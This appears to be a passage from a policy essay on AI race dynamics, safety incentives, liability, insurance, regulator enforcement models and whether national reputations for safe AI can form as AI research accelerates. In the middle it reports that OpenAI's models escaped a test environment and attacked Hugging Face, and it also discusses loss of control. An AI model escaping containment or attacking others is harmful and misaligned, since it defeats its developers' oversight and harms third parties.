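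Gan finds that labs would also slow down if they published all their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable their rivals are, but those teams can't use their rivals' discoveries, as Gan's labs can. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors can use whatever they publish.

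Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. It also doesn't require the companies to publish the audits, and customers can hardly reward the company with the best results if they never see them.

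### Harm that customers do not pay to prevent

Even buyers who pay a large premium for safety pay only for safety that benefits them. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year. Each year it saves customers $30 million by preventing mistakes, and saves other people $200 million by preventing attacks. The safeguard is worth having, but customers will pay at most $30 million for it, so a developer that installs it loses at least $20 million a year.

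Misuse is the clearest example of this external harm. A hospital might pay a premium for a model that makes fewer errors in patients' records, but even if that premium doubled, the developer might not spend any of it on preventing strangers from using the model to attack a power station.

Buying from a careful developer gives customers little protection against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it. A careless developer's system could still cause such a disaster, which would hurt those customers along with everyone else.

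Models that a company uses only internally have no customers. OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Customers could refuse to buy from a company with a poor internal safety record, but they would have to know about it, and the product they use might be working well.

Race models can hide this problem. The main model in *To regulate or not* (2019) puts the risk of unsafe development on the developer that chooses it. This gives the developer a strong reason to be careful, even without pressure from regulators or customers. A developer has much less reason to be careful if strangers suffer most of the damage.

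### Putting outside harm into the price

Liability can make a developer pay for some of the harm it causes to people who are not its customers. The developer in the earlier example would install the $50 million safeguard if courts made it pay for slightly more than a tenth of the $200 million in outside damage. Liability can also cover accidents with internal models, because the victims don't have to be customers.

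The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters. Victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used, or that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. A company also can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its victims recover at most a tenth, and its owners lose no more than if the damage had been $50 billion.

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare loss into an annual cost. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of causing $10 billion of insured damage, and a careless one has a 1 per cent chance. Before adding its costs and profit, an insurer should charge the first $10 million a year and the second $100 million. The careful developer saves $90 million a year without waiting for customers to notice its record. This works only if the insurer can tell the two apart, which is difficult with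 so few past accidents to study. Insurers also limit how much they will pay. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability, so losses above the cap fall on others.

Governments can also use their own purchases to reward safety. A health ministry buys on behalf of citizens who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack, so it has a reason to demand protection that a private hospital would not pay for. It could buy only from developers that let outsiders examine their internal models. But a government may instead use its contracts to remove a supplier's restrictions, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

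All three methods can support a reputation. Buyers can, for example, compare developers' insurance bills and treat a low one as a sign of safety. But the pressure comes from courts and public budgets at least as much as from customers' beliefs, so a country that relies on these methods is mainly regulating its developers. The methods also work less well against foreign developers with no assets or customers in the country.

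### When users watch the regulator

Liability and safety standards need officials to enforce them, and enforcement costs money. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies when regulators will enforce the rules properly. In its model, users decide whether to adopt AI, developers decide whether to pay extra to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to pay for enforcement. Over time, each group copies the choices of its most successful members.

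A developer has a reason to comply when

u × x × z > c

where u is the penalty for unsafe AI, x is the share of users who adopt AI, z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules and c is the cost of safety. If the penalty is 10, the cost is 4 and everyone uses AI, compliance pays once more than 40 per cent of regulators enforce the rules.

But if users can't tell a good regulator from a bad one, the bad one saves the cost of enforcement and loses nothing. Regulators then stop enforcing, and developers stop complying, however severe the official penalty is.

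One of two remedies that Alalawi and colleagues consider is for a government to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. These rewards shrink as developers improve, because there are fewer unsafe ones left to catch, but they produce some safe AI as long as the technology isn't too risky for users.

The other remedy is for users to refuse AI when its regulator has a bad record. In the model, regulators receive funding only when people adopt AI, so a lax regulator loses money. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which has language models play the same game, suggests the funding could come from a tax on AI sales or from public budgets that grow as more people use AI. This incentive remains even when every developer complies. If full adoption brings a regulator 5 in funding and enforcement costs 2, enforcement pays as long as more than 40 per cent of users adopt AI.

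Users also need to expect a benefit before they adopt. If an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good, at least half of developers have to comply before adoption makes sense. If it does nine times as much harm, at least nine in ten have to comply. A country with mostly unsafe products could therefore have trouble winning its first customers, even if its regulator has begun to do its job.

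This model is probably the closest formal match to selling AI on a national reputation, because a country's sales depend on its regulator's record. But it requires users to know that record and act on it, and Pew's survey suggests that ordinary people judge a foreign regulator largely by whether they like the country. A purchasing agency that follows something like the WHO's list of drug regulators would fit the model better.

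*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies users and developers who deal with each other repeatedly. It defines trust as checking less often, because checking takes time and money. Suppose each round of sales is worth 10 to a developer, safety costs 3 and the penalty for unsafe AI is 1. A safe developer then earns 7 a round from a user who never checks, while an unsafe one earns 9. A user who checks every time leaves after the first bad result, so the unsafe developer earns 9 once, which averages 0.45 a round over 20 rounds.

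With these numbers, developers gain more from safety than from cutting corners if more than about 23 per cent of users check. But once every developer is safe, each user can save money by not checking. When enough users stop, developers again gain more from cutting corners. A penalty above 3 removes that incentive, because developers then lose more by cutting corners than they save.

In Bashir and colleagues' model, the market can settle into one of three states: unsafe AI that nobody uses, unsafe AI that many people use, or safe AI that many people use. The third state requires a penalty greater than the cost of safety, and checks that are easy enough for users to do occasionally. They assume that a check reveals unsafe AI, which is reasonable for frequent mistakes but not for rare, severe failures. Someone else has to check for those failures and publish results that users can easily follow.

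### Whether a careful country loses its market

Many politicians and AI companies argue that a country that slows its developers will lose to one that does not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the resulting policy of winning first and tidying up later the "Regulation Sacrifice". It quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the same government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition in AI.

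Abiri replies that the lead would not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that drops its safety rules therefore gains a lead of only a few months and accepts dangers that last much longer. Its rivals then have a reason to drop their own rules, and all these countries become less secure as dangerous capabilities spread to hostile states and terrorists.

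Abiri also argues that good rules help companies innovate. In a pilot of NIST's risk management framework, 67 per cent of participants said the framework had streamlined their work. Funding rose by 15 per cent for financial technology firms that joined a regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. This is weak evidence for strict AI rules, because NIST's framework is voluntary and a sandbox gives a small firm help and publicity that a compulsory safety test would not. After the American drug law of 1962, by contrast, drug development became much more expensive and fewer companies launched new drugs.

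The argument about short leads is more convincing. If a rival can match a new model within months, being first is worth less, so V falls and a smaller premium is enough. But when products are so similar, customers can also leave more easily. American companies' rapid switch to cheaper Chinese models on OpenRouter shows how quickly a country could lose customers if its rules raised prices.

The cost of a delay depends on whether customers come back. A company that rents a model by the month can switch as soon as a better one appears, so a developer that launches three months late may lose only three months of sales. The loss lasts longer if customers have rebuilt their software around a competitor's model. It could become permanent if a leading model helps its developer build the next one faster, because a small lead might then grow. Abiri's figures come from a period when AI probably contributed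 much less to AI research than it does now.

Racing may also be a mistake for a country that cares only about itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing increases risks to the country that races, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. They reject the prisoner's dilemma description that supporters often use, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, a government's best response to a cautious rival may be to stay cautious itself. A reputation for restraint would then be valuable among governments, even if it did not increase software sales.

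Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that racing provokes more racing. Fernández Domingos and Han compared the players in their experiment with an evolutionary model of four strategies, including one that stays safe only under certain conditions. In the model, unsafe choices can spread through players who follow this conditional strategy, as well as through those who always cut corners. But governments have more to lose than players in a short game, and more ways to talk to each other.

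Neither side of the debate has measured how many sales a country loses when it makes its developers test for longer. The EU's decision to postpone its rules for high-risk AI suggests that governments may act on the fear of losing a market before anyone has measured the loss.

### Whether reputations can form in time

A reputation takes time to build, and AI development appears to be speeding up. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

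Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. But even a modest acceleration gives customers less time to learn about each model.

Reputations in other industries took years to change. Chinese cars took eight years to go from the Landwind's crash test to a five-star European rating, and Lie and Tingvall checked the star ratings against more than six years of accidents. By contrast, an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year.

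Suppose, for illustration, that every two years customers close half the gap between how safe they believe a developer is and how safe it actually is. If the developer becomes much safer today, customers will recognise about 16 per cent of the improvement after six months and 29 per cent after a year. Suppose also that a safety premium must be worth 500 to outweigh the rewards of speed, and would be worth 600 if customers already recognised the whole improvement. After a year, customers would be paying at a rate worth only 174, so if the race is over by then, the developer would have done better to move faster.

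Customers have the most trouble seeing the fastest progress. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump with its Mythos model. The acceleration became clear only when METR included internal models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy would also make a deserved reputation slower to build.

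Even evaluators with unusual access can report late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. It published these conclusions on 5 November, almost four months later, so a customer who relied on METR would not have learned of them until then.

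A country may have much less time to build a reputation for trustworthy AI than past experience suggests. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that AI must make researchers' work roughly ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because experiments still need computing power. If better AI then speeds up research further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain. If the extrapolation is roughly right, a country that starts building a reputation now will get almost no benefit from it before the most important decisions are made.

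Some reputations can still matter over such a short period. Customers judge companies and regulators as well as individual models, so a developer with a good name can carry it over to its next model. Losing a good name also takes much less time than earning one, and Volkswagen lost its good name within days. A trusted developer may therefore avoid a shortcut for fear of exposure, even in a race too short for anyone to earn new trust. AI might also speed up safety testing, which would reduce λ by letting a developer do the same checks with less delay.

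A country without a good reputation has fewer options. The quickest is probably to have its products tested by a body that foreign buyers already trust, as Chinese carmakers did with Euro NCAP, but AI has no equivalent body.
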